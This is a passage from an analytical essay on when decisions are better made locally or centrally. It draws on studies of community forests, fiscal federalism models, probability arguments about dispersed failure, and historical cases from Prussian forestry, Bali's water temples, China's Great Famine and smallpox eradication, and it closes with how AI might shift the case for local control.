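Indonesia's districts also show how capture depends on officials' incentives. In the 2011 version of the same study, illegal logging increased dramatically in the years before local elections. Districts that received more oil and gas revenue allowed less logging at first, probably because their officials had more to lose if caught, but over half of that effect later disappeared. Community forests are also vulnerable to capture. *Engaging Sustainable Reforestation and Forest Protection in the Wallacea Line, Indonesia* (Ngongo, Njurumana and colleagues, 2025) describes local elites who gained control of these forests and misused them.

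Returning control of the forests to the ministry in Jakarta might not have ended the capture. Under Suharto, the ministry had awarded most logging concessions to a small group of conglomerates close to the regime's leaders.

### Community forests without enough support

During Madagascar's political crisis from 2009 to 2014, foreign governments cut or stopped their aid. *The effect of a political crisis on performance of community forests* (Neugarten, Rasolofoson and colleagues, 2024) compared 362 community forests with 45 state-mandated protected areas. The community forests lost trees about three times as fast throughout, but they were also closer to roads and villages. The researchers therefore matched small patches of community forest with similar patches inside the protected areas, and adjusted for changes such as drought and the price of rice.

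During most of the crisis, the matched patches did not differ significantly, and both kinds lost forest faster than before. From 2014 to 2017, the community forests lost 1.7 to 2.4 percentage points more of their tree cover each year, or about 36,000 hectares over the four years, with a margin of error of nearly 29,000. They continued to do worse after 2017, but the difference was no longer statistically significant.

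Neugarten and colleagues suggest several reasons but cannot separate their effects. Community forests received no central funding, so they may have suffered most when conservation money ran out. Outside loggers may have moved in, local elites may have taken over, or poor residents may have cleared land to grow food. This was one crisis in one country, but it weakens any general claim that local management holds up better under stress.

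*Forest conservation effectiveness of community forests may decline in the future* (Ota, Ota et al., 2023) examined Cambodian community forests founded between 1997 and 2010. On average, once a community forest was established, its canopy cover was 2.3 percentage points higher than that of similar land elsewhere, and the advantage grew by about half a point a year. Canopy cover still declined in both places, but more slowly in the community forests.

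The newer forests did less well. On land that was forested at the start, the annual gain was about 0.08 points smaller for each year later that a forest was founded. A forest founded ten years later therefore gained about 0.8 points less per year, which is more than enough to cancel the average advantage. The "decline" in the title is this difference between older and newer schemes, not a sign that each scheme gets worse with age. One possible reason, which the study did not test, is that charities and government agencies could give the first few groups plenty of help but had less for each group as the number grew. If so, a successful pilot is poor evidence that a national programme would work, which matters for Cambodia's plan to have 2 million hectares of community forest by 2029.

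Nepal's programme gives village groups formal control of forests, and Oldekop and colleagues linked it to less deforestation. But *Does Collective Action Sequester Carbon?* (Bluffstone, Somanathan and colleagues, 2018) found that forests in the programme stored no more carbon than forests outside it. Collective action by villagers mattered much more, and forests without it may have held as little as 34% of the carbon of forests with it. *Community Forestry Management Mechanisms behind a success story in Nepal* (2021) describes the comparison forests as informally managed by communities, so official status may have added little to what villagers were already doing.

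The formal programme may still have other benefits. In its account of the research, UN-REDD, the United Nations programme on forest emissions, says that forests under the formal groups had more tree diversity and no less carbon. *Do Formal Community Forestry Programs Improve Collective Action and Forest Outcomes?* (2024), which drew on 1,300 households using 130 forests, found that the programme had a strong positive effect. Together, the Nepalese studies suggest checking whether a group meets, patrols and enforces its rules before crediting its legal status.

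### Spotting the cause early

These cases suggest some early signs of each kind of failure, though none is conclusive.

| Source of failure | Early sign | Evidence that would strengthen the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Spillover | Harm collects near a boundary or just beyond it | The pattern moves when the boundary moves |
| Capture | Permits or enforcement change with elections or officials' income | Harm rises even where the activity is illegal |
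| Weak capacity | Rules stay in force but patrols and meetings stop | Results recover when money and staff return |
| Outside pressure | Offenders come from elsewhere, or losses follow new roads and rising prices | Well-run and badly run groups both lose ground |

The remedy depends on why local control is failing. If a decision affects people outside the local boundary, whoever makes it needs to answer to people on both sides. If a local body has been captured, audits and vetoes are a better remedy than moving the decision to a wider body, which may be just as easy to capture. A group with weak capacity may need only money and training, and can keep its authority. If the pressure comes from outside, the state needs to defend local rights, as in the Amazon's Indigenous territories and under the design principle of recognition.

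### Oates's theorem

The economist Wallace Oates made the standard argument for local choice in 1972. His decentralization theorem assumes that central provision saves no money and that no district's choice affects another. Under those conditions, giving each district the level of a service that suits it best is at least as good as giving every district the same level. This is almost true by definition, because a district that liked the common level could choose it. The theorem becomes more useful once the analysis includes spillovers between districts.

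Suppose two farming districts must decide how many days a month farmers may burn their fields. One district's ideal is 2 days and the other's is 8. A district's loss is the square of its distance from its ideal, so missing it by 3 days gives a loss of 9. Each day of burning also sends smoke over the border, which adds *s* to the neighbour's loss.

Left alone, each district chooses the number of burning days it prefers and ignores the smoke it sends next door. If a district cut its burning by *c* days, it would lose *c*² and save its neighbour *sc*. The net gain is largest when *c* = *s*/2, where it equals *s*²/4. Each district misses this gain, so local choice falls short of the best plan by *s*²/2.

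A centre that must set one level for both districts would do best to choose 5 − *s*/2. This level takes the smoke into account but is 3 days away from the best plan for each district, so the shortfall is 9 + 9 = 18, whatever the value of *s*.

Local choice wins while *s*²/2 is less than 18, which means while *s* is below 6. At *s* = 2, local choice loses only 2 and the uniform policy loses 18. At *s* = 8, local choice loses 32, so the uniform policy is better. (When *s* is above 4, the best plan would give the first district a negative number of burning days. Ruling that out changes both shortfalls equally, so the crossover stays at 6.)

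For any pair of ideals in the example, the crossover equals the gap between them, so local choice beats a uniform rule as long as a unit of policy harms the neighbour by less than that gap. A centre is worth having only if it also acts on the spillover. If it set the rule at 5 days, midway between the two ideals, and ignored the smoke, it would do worse than local choice by 18 at every value of *s*.

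### If the centre can tailor its policy

The theorem's weak point is its assumption that a centre must treat every district alike. Oates later defended this assumption by citing the centre's limited information and political or constitutional pressure for equal treatment. But central governments do build different roads in different places. If the centre in the example knew both ideals and cared equally about both districts, it could choose the best plan, and would then beat local choice whenever there was any spillover.

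The centre can do better than local decision-making even with imperfect knowledge. If it misjudges each district's ideal by *e* days, its shortfall is 2*e*², which is smaller than the local shortfall of *s*²/2 as long as *e* is less than *s*/2. At *s* = 2, then, the centre must judge each district's ideal to within one day. Better information makes centralization more attractive, so AI's ability to tailor policy could change the result.

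The centre can also correct the spillover without knowing either ideal, by charging each district *s* for every day of burning. Each district will then choose to burn *s*/2 fewer days. Even a badly estimated charge improves on local choice, provided it is above zero and below twice the true cost.

Where the spillover is a benefit, such as a park that people from neighbouring districts also visit, the equivalent is a matching grant, in which the centre adds to local spending in proportion. Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart (2024), in *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century*, explain that larger spillovers justify a higher matching rate. They also describe models in which districts reach an efficient result without central help, for instance by paying one another, but think these are probably exceptions.

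Another compromise is a central minimum that districts may exceed with their own money. *Tobin Meets Oates* examines people who care that everyone, including strangers in other districts, receives enough of a service. For a relevant range of such preferences, the paper found this arrangement more efficient than every other system it analysed.

### Besley and Coate's political reply

If a central government is benevolent and can tailor its policy to each district, very little of the traditional case for local choice remains. Besley and Coate (2003), in *Centralized versus decentralized provision of local public goods*, therefore look for a political argument for local choice. When a central government pays for local projects out of common taxes, each district wants more for itself because the others share the bill. Representatives bring this conflict into the legislature.

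In one version of their model, two districts each elect a representative, and chance decides which of the two controls spending. Suppose the districts are identical and each would build 10 hectares of park if it had to pay the full cost. If a park benefits only local residents, each district builds 10 hectares when it decides for itself. Under central control, the winning district pays half the cost of its own park, so it builds 20 hectares and gives the other district none. Better information would not prevent this, because the winner already knows what the other district wants.

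Spillovers reduce the conflict. If residents value both districts' parks equally, whoever is in control builds 10 hectares in each, which is the best result. Local choice would then produce only 5 in each, because neither district counts the benefit to the other. For identical districts, the model's equations imply that local choice remains better until residents put about 32% of their total weight on the other district's park (50% would mean they valued both equally). In Oates's version, central control of identical districts is better as soon as there is any spillover.

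A more cooperative legislature doesn't remove the problem. If representatives give equal weight to each other's wishes, voters in each district can gain by electing someone who wants more spending than they do. When spillovers are small, both districts do this and the government overspends.

*Accountability and decentralisation in government* (Seabright, 1996) identifies a related drawback. Centralization helps coordinate policy, but it makes any one region's welfare less likely to decide whether the government is re-elected. A national government that needs to win only three of five regions can neglect the other two, whereas a regional government depends on its own region for all its votes.

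### A checklist for allocating decisions

Four questions, taken in this order, can help to place a decision.

1. **Who is affected?** If nearly all the costs fall inside the district, the decision should start there. If they don't, look for the smallest body that includes the people affected, which for a polluted river is more likely to be the river basin than the nation. Effects can also travel through markets. Indonesian districts lowered one another's log prices, and Agrawal and colleagues describe districts that set taxes on capital too low for fear that it will move next door. A small spillover between districts that want very different things still favours local choice.

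2. **Who knows?** Knowing the size of a spillover is different from knowing how best to reduce it. A basin authority can measure the sewage that crosses each border, while a county may know better whether to build sewers, change its zoning or fine polluters. The wider body should then set a limit or a charge and leave the method to the county. The whole decision should move only if the wider body can also judge local conditions well enough to make up for what it gets wrong.

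3. **Who can be removed?** People downstream can't vote out a mayor upstream, so they need a say in some wider body. But moving the decision to a national government may leave them with very little influence there too. The option of moving away is only a partial substitute for a vote. The studies that Agrawal and colleagues review show people moving to places where industrial pollution has fallen, but also show communities becoming more alike over time, when the theory predicts that people should sort themselves into increasingly different ones. Where people can neither remove an authority nor easily leave it, some other body should be able to audit or block its decisions.

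4. **How reversible is the error?** If a mistake is cheap to undo, districts can try different policies and copy whatever works. Forest clearance is much harder to undo. The Cambodian study found no detectable recovery of lost forest within nine years, and Madagascar's forests show little natural regrowth. Decisions like these should need the consent of more than one body. If two bodies each wrongly approve one harmful proposal in ten, and their mistakes are independent, requiring both to agree lets through 1 in 100. Letting either one approve lets through 19 in 100. For a weakest-link hazard, where one centre's failure harms everyone, a common minimum rule has to bind every centre, including those that would never have agreed to it.

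## Judging whether dispersed decisions prevent large disasters

Short studies of canals, forests and police departments can't show how well dispersed control prevents rare disasters. Simple probability is more useful because it gives clear answers once we know how failures combine. There are also a few famous disasters and successes in history, but these are harder to interpret because most central plans that failed badly went wrong in several ways at once.

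### Ten centres against one

Suppose a country has ten regions, and anyone who sets farm policy has a 5% chance of getting it disastrously wrong. If one ministry decides for everybody, the whole country fails 5% of the time. If each region decides for itself, and their mistakes are independent, all ten fail together with probability 0.05¹⁰, or about once in ten trillion trials. The average loss is half a region per trial either way. However, the chance that at least one region fails rises from 5% under the ministry to about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰) when the regions decide separately.

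Which arrangement is safer depends on how many failures the country can survive.

| The country collapses if at least this many regions fail | Chance with ten independent centres | Chance with one centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 5% |
| 2 | 8.6% | 5% |
| 3 | 1.2% | 5% |
| 5 | 0.006% | 5% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 trillion | 5% |

With these numbers, dispersal protects the country only if it can survive two regions failing at once. That condition is easy to meet for crop failures, since eight regions with good harvests can usually feed the other two. A better-staffed ministry that erred only 1% of the time would be slightly safer than the regions in the third row too, but still far more dangerous in the last two.

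The first row describes a weakest-link hazard. Imagine ten villages behind one sea wall, each looking after its own stretch. A breach anywhere floods them all, so ten villages that each have a 5% chance of neglecting the wall face a 40% chance of a flood. To bring that down to 5%, each village would have to cut its own chance of error to about 0.5%. More villages would make things worse, and with a hundred of them a flood would be almost certain. (The same arithmetic is behind the worry about open-weight AI models, if a single user could do catastrophic harm with one.)

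Shared mistakes can undo most of the protection against total failure, as with the fishing villages that copied one handbook. Suppose that once in a hundred trials, the agronomists in all ten regions make the same mistake because they relied on a faulty textbook. The chance of total failure is about 1%. Dispersal is still safer than the single ministry, but by a factor of five instead of 500 billion. Separate AI systems built in similar ways could also share a flaw and fail together.

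*Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (Sah, 1991) applies this logic to rulers, comparing them to investment managers who each handle an equal share of a country's wealth. If the managers are equally good on average, having fewer of them leaves the expected return unchanged but makes the actual return vary more. A very centralized country might get Lee Kuan Yew, who presided over Singapore's rapid growth, or it might get Idi Amin, who ruined Uganda.

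Wider swings can eventually lower the average too. Sah gives the example of a country that loses its credit rating under one bad ruler. Loans become expensive and projects stop, and the damage can last for many years. If each ruler has a 5% chance of causing such a collapse, the chance of at least one collapse over 14 rulers is just over 50%.

Defenders of central rule can argue that a country with only a few powerful posts can fill them very carefully, as imperial China tried to do with its examinations. Sah replies that candidates learn to pass the tests through coaching, and that the tests change more slowly than the skills a country needs. A larger group of decision-makers is more likely to include someone with the right skills for an unforeseen situation.

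The data fit Sah's prediction. *Democracy and the Variability of Economic Performance* (2002) found that growth rates varied more in more centralized countries, and that both the best and worst performers were more likely to be autocracies. Autocracy is a rough measure of centralization, though. Poverty or dependence on a single export could make a country both more autocratic and more volatile.

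### Who can say yes and who can say no

In the arithmetic so far, each centre decides alone for its own territory. Often, though, several people judge the same proposal, and the result depends on how their judgements combine. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared two ways of combining them. In a "hierarchy", a proposal goes ahead only if one evaluator approves it and passes it up to a second, who also approves it. In a "polyarchy", the evaluators work side by side, so a proposal that one rejects can go to the other, and a single approval is enough.

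Suppose 50 good and 50 bad proposals arrive, and each of two evaluators approves 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. If their errors are independent, the hierarchy, which requires both to approve, accepts 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the good proposals and 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the bad ones, or 32 good and 2 bad. The polyarchy rejects a proposal only if both evaluators do, so it accepts 96% of the good ones and 36% of the bad ones, or 48 good and 18 bad.

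If a good proposal gains 10 and a bad one loses 10, the hierarchy and the polyarchy each gain 300. If a bad proposal loses only 2, the polyarchy gains 444 and the hierarchy 316. But if a bad proposal loses 100, the hierarchy gains 120 while the polyarchy loses 1,320. A country should therefore have many possible sponsors for a new crop variety, but several bodies able to veto a dam that could flood a valley.

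Adding evaluators widens the difference. With ten evaluators, the polyarchy approves 89% of bad proposals, while the hierarchy approves almost none but also rejects 89% of good ones.

These labels don't match "centralized" and "polycentric" neatly. A law that needs the consent of two legislative chambers and can still be struck down in court has passed through a hierarchy in Sah and Stiglitz's sense, even though none of the three bodies commands the others. And as Indonesia's logging permits showed, a polycentric system may share out the power to approve instead of the power to block. Only sharing the power to block protects against a weakest-link hazard. An ordinary chain of command provides little of a hierarchy's protection if subordinates approve whatever they think the boss wants, because then their judgements aren't independent.

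### Germany's spruce forests

A central plan can fail because the planners had bad data, forced people to go along with it, or pursued an objective that left out something important. Optimizing hard for one target is a further danger because it tends to use up reserves and remove variety, so a small mistake in the data or the objective does more damage than it would if the planners had optimized less. Historical failures are evidence about optimization only to the extent that we can separate its effects from those of the other three causes.

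The political scientist James Scott opened *Seeing Like a State* (1998) with the forestry that developed in Prussia and Saxony in the late eighteenth century. Officials wanted a steady income from timber, so foresters calculated how much wood a standard tree of each size and age would yield. Over time they replaced mixed forest with rows of trees of a single species and age, often Norway spruce, which were easy to count, fell and sell. The plan did not account for the grazing, firewood and medicinal plants that villagers got from the old forest, or for the undergrowth, fungi and insects that kept its soil fertile.

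The first generation of spruce grew very well. Spruce takes around 80 years to mature, so the damage became obvious only when the second generation grew poorly, about a century after the first planting. Scott reports that production fell by 20–30% in the affected stands. Uniform forests were also more vulnerable to storms and pests. Foresters later tried to restore some of what they had removed by adding nesting boxes for birds and specially raised ant colonies.

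This is the best evidence about optimization itself among the historical cases here. The foresters measured timber carefully, and for decades they got what they wanted. But their objective was too narrow, and pursuing it thoroughly removed the variety that would have limited the harm. Still, a drop of 20–30% after a century of good harvests is hardly a catastrophe, and an official in 1800 might have knowingly accepted that trade. Other things also damaged these soils. For instance, villagers removed nutrients by raking up fallen leaves and needles for animal bedding, and foresters planted some of the spruce on unsuitable ground.

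The case is much weaker evidence against having a single centre, because Germany was then divided into separate states, and the method spread among them through forestry schools and textbooks. Private owners planted spruce as well. When drought and bark beetles killed trees on about half a million hectares of German forest between 2018 and 2021, spruce suffered most, whoever owned it. Many independent owners had made the same choice, much like the ten regions that shared one faulty textbook.

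In Scott's account, simplified planning led to the worst disasters only when combined with excessive faith in scientific design, a state willing to use force, and a society too weak to resist. If that is right, a plan is far less dangerous when people can refuse it.

### Bali's water temples

Rice farmers on Bali belong to associations called *subaks*, each of which manages the water for a block of terraces. If all the subaks on a river plant at once, they need more water than it carries, but if they plant at different times, rice is always growing somewhere and pests move from field to field. The pests starve when neighbouring subaks harvest and leave their fields fallow at the same time. According to *Cooperation, Games, and Ecological Feedback* (Lansing and Miller, 2004), pests destroy about 1% of the crop under synchronized harvests and can destroy more than half under continual cropping.

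Farmers agree on their schedules through a network of water temples. In one system, representatives of ten subaks meet once a year at a shared temple to choose a planting pattern. The temple has no power to enforce the decision.

Lansing and Miller use a game between one upstream and one downstream farmer to explain why farmers follow it anyway. Suppose a full harvest is 100. If the two plant at the same time, the upstream farmer gets 100 and the downstream farmer, short of water, gets 70. If they plant at different times and pests take half of each crop, both get 50. Both farmers therefore prefer to plant at the same time, and they only need someone to set the date.

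If pests took only 20 from each farmer, the downstream farmer would rather plant separately and get 80, even though planting together would produce more in total, 170 against 160. The upstream farmer can persuade the downstream farmer to plant together by giving up some water. If the upstream farmer loses 15 and the downstream farmer gains 15, both get 85, more than either would get by planting separately. In a survey, farmers in upstream subaks did worry more about pests, and those in downstream subaks more about water.

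In the 1970s, the government promoted new high-yielding rice varieties and ordered farmers to grow two or three crops a year. By 1977, farmers had planted the new varieties on 70% of the terraces in south-central Bali, and the temples no longer controlled the planting schedule. District offices soon reported chaos in the water supply and rapidly growing numbers of pests. A rice variety that resisted an insect called the brown planthopper succumbed to a virus, and a variety that resisted the virus succumbed to a fungus. Pests destroyed nearly the whole crop in some places, and output dropped sharply between 1982 and 1985. Farmers pressed for a return to coordinated planting, and officials eventually supported it.

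The anthropologist Stephen Lansing and the ecologist James Kremer then built a computer model of 172 subaks on two rivers. IWMI's *Old Ways Restored after 'Experts' Fail* describes how they used it to compare seven ways of managing the terraces, from a single schedule for everyone to 172 separate ones. Coordination at a middle scale, in groups about the size of the temple networks, did best. When every subak planted independently, pests eventually took up to 100% of the crop, so the model is as much evidence against fragmentation as against uniformity.

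In another version of the model, each subak copied the schedule of whichever neighbour had the best harvest. Within ten simulated years, patterns like those of the real temple networks appeared. Lansing, Thurner and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptive self-organization of Bali's ancient rice terraces*, got a similar result from a simpler model, and found that the sizes of its synchronized patches closely matched those in satellite images. The match came where the model's pressures from pests and water were evenly balanced, a setting the researchers chose in advance. Janssen (2007), in *Coordination in irrigation systems*, reran the original model and found that the subaks' ability to organize themselves was sensitive to how pests behaved and how farmers made decisions.

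Pesticides offer a rival explanation for the outbreaks. Nearly 100 species prey on the brown planthopper, and pesticides kill many of them more readily than the planthopper itself. Asian Scientist's *Fast-Breeding Insect Devastates Java's Rice* (2014) reports a series of worsening outbreaks in Indonesia from 1974–75 to 1985–86, including on Java, which has no network of water temples. President Suharto responded by banning 57 pesticides, and about 20 much better years followed. If pesticides were the main cause, a central order did much to end a problem that earlier central policy had created.

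Both explanations are probably partly right. On Java, synchronized planting has controlled pests well over areas of 10 to 100 hectares, but poorly over thousands of hectares, where the pests' natural enemies recovered too slowly after a long fallow period.

The Balinese order caused harm mainly because officials had a bad model of the terraces. They counted harvests per year and dismissed the temples as a "rice cult". A planner with Lansing and Kremer's simulation could have chosen the temple schedule, so the case doesn't show that central planning must fail here. The national policy also was not a failure on average. Indonesia's rice yields roughly doubled over the 1970s and 1980s, and by 1984 the country grew enough rice to feed itself. A ministry that had tried its new schedule on a few subaks first could have kept most of those gains and found the pest problem with much less damage.

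### China's grain quotas

China's Great Famine of 1959–61 killed between 16.5 and 45 million people, most of them in the countryside. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, estimate that the countryside had enough food overall. After the government took its share of the 1959 harvest, rural areas still had about 2,300 calories per person per day. By their estimate, people needed about 800 to prevent mass death and about 1,900 for heavy labour and healthy children. The food must have been distributed very unevenly. Death rates were higher in provinces that produced more food per person, but only during the famine.

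They explain this by the way the state collected grain. The state aimed to take everything beyond what villagers needed to eat and sow. It set each region's quota in advance, using harvest figures that were often two or more years old, and could not easily change the quota when a harvest failed.

In a hypothetical example, two regions each need 100 units of grain to live on. The fertile region normally grows 200 and the poor one 120, so the state sets their quotas at the normal surplus, 100 and 20. Then both harvests fall by 15%, to 170 and 102. Each region could still feed itself, with 72 units left over between them. But the state collects the full 120, leaving 70 in the fertile region and 82 in the poor one. People starve in both regions, and the shortage is worse in the fertile one.

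Meng and colleagues estimate that this mechanism explains 32–43% of the deaths. Differences in how zealously provinces followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign for rapid industrialization, did not account for the pattern. The campaign may still have caused many of the other deaths, and it helped reduce the harvest by moving workers and land out of farming.

Bad data contributed to the disaster, but the leadership had made its own information worse. A purge in 1957 removed many of the officials who compiled statistics. A small committee made nearly all the decisions, and Mao cut its meetings from twice a week to six times a year. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, warned colleagues that famine was possible, and they did not act. Better statistics might have made little difference, because the leaders refused to believe bad news.

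Coercion turned the shortage into mass starvation. The state had banned peasants from storing their own grain for a bad year and from buying food in private markets, and it stopped them from moving elsewhere. Each of these options would have been a small, separate safeguard.

Optimization also contributed, because the quotas left no margin for error. If the planners in the example had let each region keep 130 units instead of 100, they would have taken 70 from the fertile region and nothing from the poor one. After the bad harvest, the regions would have had 100 and 102, and nobody would have starved. China later kept much the same collection system but took a smaller share of the harvest, about 10% in 1965 compared with nearly 30% in 1960, and had no more famines. It's hard to tell how much the larger margin helped, because the government also dropped some of its harshest policies and no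 later harvest fell as far as the one in 1959.

Local control does not always prevent famine. If each region in the example had kept its own grain, both would have survived that year, but a region whose harvest fell to 80 would have needed outside help. In Bengal in 1943, markets failed to provide such help, partly because rural labourers could not afford food from areas with a surplus. In China, the central government ended the famine in 1961 by sending large amounts of grain to the countryside and importing more.

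### Europe's many states

After the fall of Rome, nobody reunited Europe for long, whereas a single emperor often ruled most of China. *The Fractured Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2020) names Eric Jones, Joel Mokyr and Walter Scheidel among those who credit this fragmentation with Western Europe's economic rise. On this view, rulers had to compete for trade, skilled people and military strength, and thinkers persecuted by one ruler could find protection under another.

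Christopher Columbus's search for a sponsor is a common illustration. Portugal turned him down, and so did Spain's rulers before they changed their minds. In China, the imperial court ended the voyages of Zheng He's fleet in the 1430s, and his admirals had no rival Chinese court to approach. Europe acted as a polyarchy in Sah and Stiglitz's sense, because a voyage needed only one sponsor.

This seems to conflict with Sah's prediction that dispersed systems avoid both extremes, but the difference is that states can copy each other. If ten states each have a 5% chance of finding a very good policy, there's a 40% chance that at least one finds it, and then the other nine can adopt it. The calculation is the same as for the sea wall, but here one success is enough for everyone. Dispersal works best when decision-makers can copy each other's successes without being harmed by each other's failures.

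Europe's failures sometimes spread beyond where they began. The Thirty Years' War (1618–48) killed perhaps a fifth of the people of the Holy Roman Empire, and it grew as one outside power after another joined in. Experts advised the Portuguese and Spanish crowns against backing Columbus, and they were right that he had badly underestimated the distance to Asia. His voyages went ahead and led to conquest and epidemics that devastated the peoples of the Americas, who had no say in whether a European ruler should sponsor him. But political unity didn't bring China lasting peace. The Taiping Rebellion of 1850–64, a civil war inside a single empire, killed at least 20 million people.

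One weakness of the European case as a test of dispersed power is that it happened only once. Coal and overseas colonies may explain much of the growth. India was also divided for long periods without an industrial revolution, and Europe had been divided for more than a thousand years before its own. That revolution began in Britain, which was more unified than many of its neighbours. The case also has little to do with optimization. Chinese emperors governed through a small bureaucracy that left much of daily life to local people, and they weren't maximizing any one stated objective. The history is better evidence that people benefit from being able to move elsewhere.

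### Smallpox

Smallpox killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century. It was a weakest-link hazard, because as long as the virus circulated in one country, every other country had to keep vaccinating. If ten countries each had a 95% chance of eliminating it on their own, there would still be a 40% chance that it survived in at least one of them. Countries acting separately also had too little reason to pay for eliminating it in the last and hardest places, which might be on another continent.

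In 1967, the World Health Organization (WHO) began an intensified programme to eradicate smallpox. It tested vaccines, collected reports of cases and sent help where the disease persisted. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. A central body had pursued one simple objective across the whole world and achieved a result that local action alone would have been very unlikely to produce.

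The smallpox eradication programme was less centralized in its methods than in its goal. The WHO could not order governments to take part, so each country ran its own campaign with outside advice, money and vaccine. The original plan was to vaccinate at least 80% of each population. In eastern Nigeria in late 1966, a team that was short of vaccine instead found each outbreak quickly and vaccinated the people around it. This worked so well that it spread to other countries and became central to the programme. A strict order to meet the 80% target could have prevented the team from discovering this method.

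The smallpox programme had advantages that most central plans lack. Smallpox has no animal host, its rash is easy to recognize, and one vaccination protects people for years. The number of cases also measured almost exactly what everyone wanted to reduce, so there was little danger of meeting the target without achieving the goal. The WHO's campaign to eradicate malaria, which began in 1955, had no vaccine and no distinctive rash to identify cases. It relied heavily on spraying the insecticide DDT, and the WHO gave up eradication as a global goal in 1969. In the smallpox programme, some vaccination teams in South Asia used force on people who refused.

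In 1978, a year after the last natural case of smallpox, the virus infected and killed a medical photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, England. Dozens of laboratories had held samples of the virus. Over the next few years they destroyed them or handed them over, until only two official collections remained, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union. Because an escape from any one laboratory could have restarted the disease everywhere, each laboratory that gave up its samples made the world safer.

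## Deciding whether AI removes the need for local decision-makers

Ignorance contributed to the failures of central planning in Bali and China, and it is partly why Oates's theorem assumes a centre that treats every district alike. AI could supply much of the missing knowledge, which would greatly weaken one argument for local control. Other arguments would survive, because local control also affects how hard people work to learn things, whether they report what they learn honestly, and what they can do about a bad ruler.

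### The socialist calculation debate

The argument over what a planner can know goes back to 1920. Ludwig von Mises, in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, pointed out that if the state owns every mine and factory, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market prices. A planner then can't work out whether a bridge that needs more steel is cheaper than one that needs more concrete.

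In theory, a planner could find the right prices by solving a huge set of equations. The economists Friedrich Hayek and Lionel Robbins thought this was impossible in practice. Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that nobody needed to solve the equations directly. A planning board could start with any prices, then raise them for goods in shortage and lower them for goods in surplus. Thirty years later, in *The Computer and the Market*, Lange thought this trial and error was old-fashioned because a computer could solve the equations in less than a second. But he accepted that some economic problems might be too complex for any computer, and that someone still had to choose the objective of a long-term plan.

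*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) raised a problem that faster computers don't solve. A central planner's equations need data, and Hayek argued that the relevant knowledge "never exists in concentrated or integrated form". One person knows that a machine is standing idle, and another knows that a ship is about to leave half empty. Officials lose much of this knowledge when they compile statistics, because they lump together things that differ in place and quality. The knowledge also goes out of date quickly. Hayek therefore wanted to leave decisions to the "man on the spot".

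That person also needs some information from elsewhere, and prices provide it. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive, and people all over the world use less of it without having to know why.

For Hayek, the choice between central and local planning depended largely on whether it is easier to give a central authority all the local facts or to give individuals enough background to fit their plans together. AI could make both much easier, so it isn't obvious which kind of planning it favors.

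### A headquarters and its cafés

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, think very powerful AI will mostly help the centre. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run cafés. Each manager puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Afterwards all three bargain over the proceeds, and each one's share depends on what they could earn without the others. Managers who own their cafés can still earn from them if the talks fail, so they have more reason to make the effort. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use the model to work out who should own the cafés to maximise the total surplus.

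Suppose first that Hayek was right and managers can't pass on what they know. Headquarters can own both cafés, but each is useless without its manager. Central ownership then weakens the managers' incentives and gains nothing, so the managers should own the cafés.

Now suppose AI can extract that knowledge from sales records and transcripts, so that headquarters can hold a copy. The answer depends on two numbers:

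- **The coordination gain, λ,** is how many times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés together. If λ is 1.5, the effort is worth 50% more.
- **Local autonomy, α,** is the share of that effort's ordinary value that the manager could realize with the café but without headquarters. It runs from 0 to 1.

The model divides the surplus by the Shapley value, which averages what each party adds over every order in which the three could join. For a manager, this puts a weight of 1/6 on working with headquarters alone and 1/2 on working independently. (The remaining 1/3 is for all three working together, which is worth the same whoever owns the cafés.)

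Suppose the ordinary value of some extra effort is 1. If headquarters owns both cafés, the manager's reward from the first two terms is λ/6, because a manager with no café earns nothing independently. If the managers own the cafés, it is 1/6 + α/2. The reward is larger under central ownership when λ > 1 + 3α. At α = 0.2, this means coordination must make effort more than 60% more valuable.

Headquarters may also be unable to handle so much information. If there are N cafés and it can process only K of them, central ownership wins when

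λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With ten cafés and α = 0.2, the second bracket is 1 + 0.2 × 11/9, or about 1.24.

| Cafés that headquarters can process (K) | N/K | Central ownership wins if λ is above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.24 |

If AI let headquarters process information from all ten cafés instead of two, the coordination gain needed to justify central control would fall from more than sixfold to about 24%, even if the managers remained just as skilled.

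Part of this steep fall comes from the formula's severe assumption that a café's manager gets no credit for working with headquarters if headquarters can't process that café. If the café kept its ordinary, uncoordinated value instead, the threshold at K = 2 would be about 2.2, and extra capacity would make much less difference.

These conditions are also sufficient rather than necessary, so a λ below the threshold doesn't prove that local ownership is best. Headquarters may still be the better owner, for instance if its own investment matters far more than the managers'.

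The model measures surplus but not abuse of power, which is a bigger limitation when judging a safeguard. It assumes that all the parties agree at the start on who will own what, a choice that villagers under a ministry seldom get. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also treat it as an advantage that headquarters can punish one manager by withholding access to the whole network. This makes contracts easier to enforce, but it would also make it easier for headquarters to mistreat a manager, and the model doesn't count that harm.

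### The evidence from retailing

Shops provide the clearest examples of headquarters taking over local decisions. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies built a computer system that told each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder, Debbi Fields, said a manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central staff came to decide which items each store stocked and how much of each.

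Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also report that the market share of the four largest American retailers rose from under 15% in the 1970s to more than 40%. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees received more than half of retail spending in 1982 but only about a quarter by 2017.

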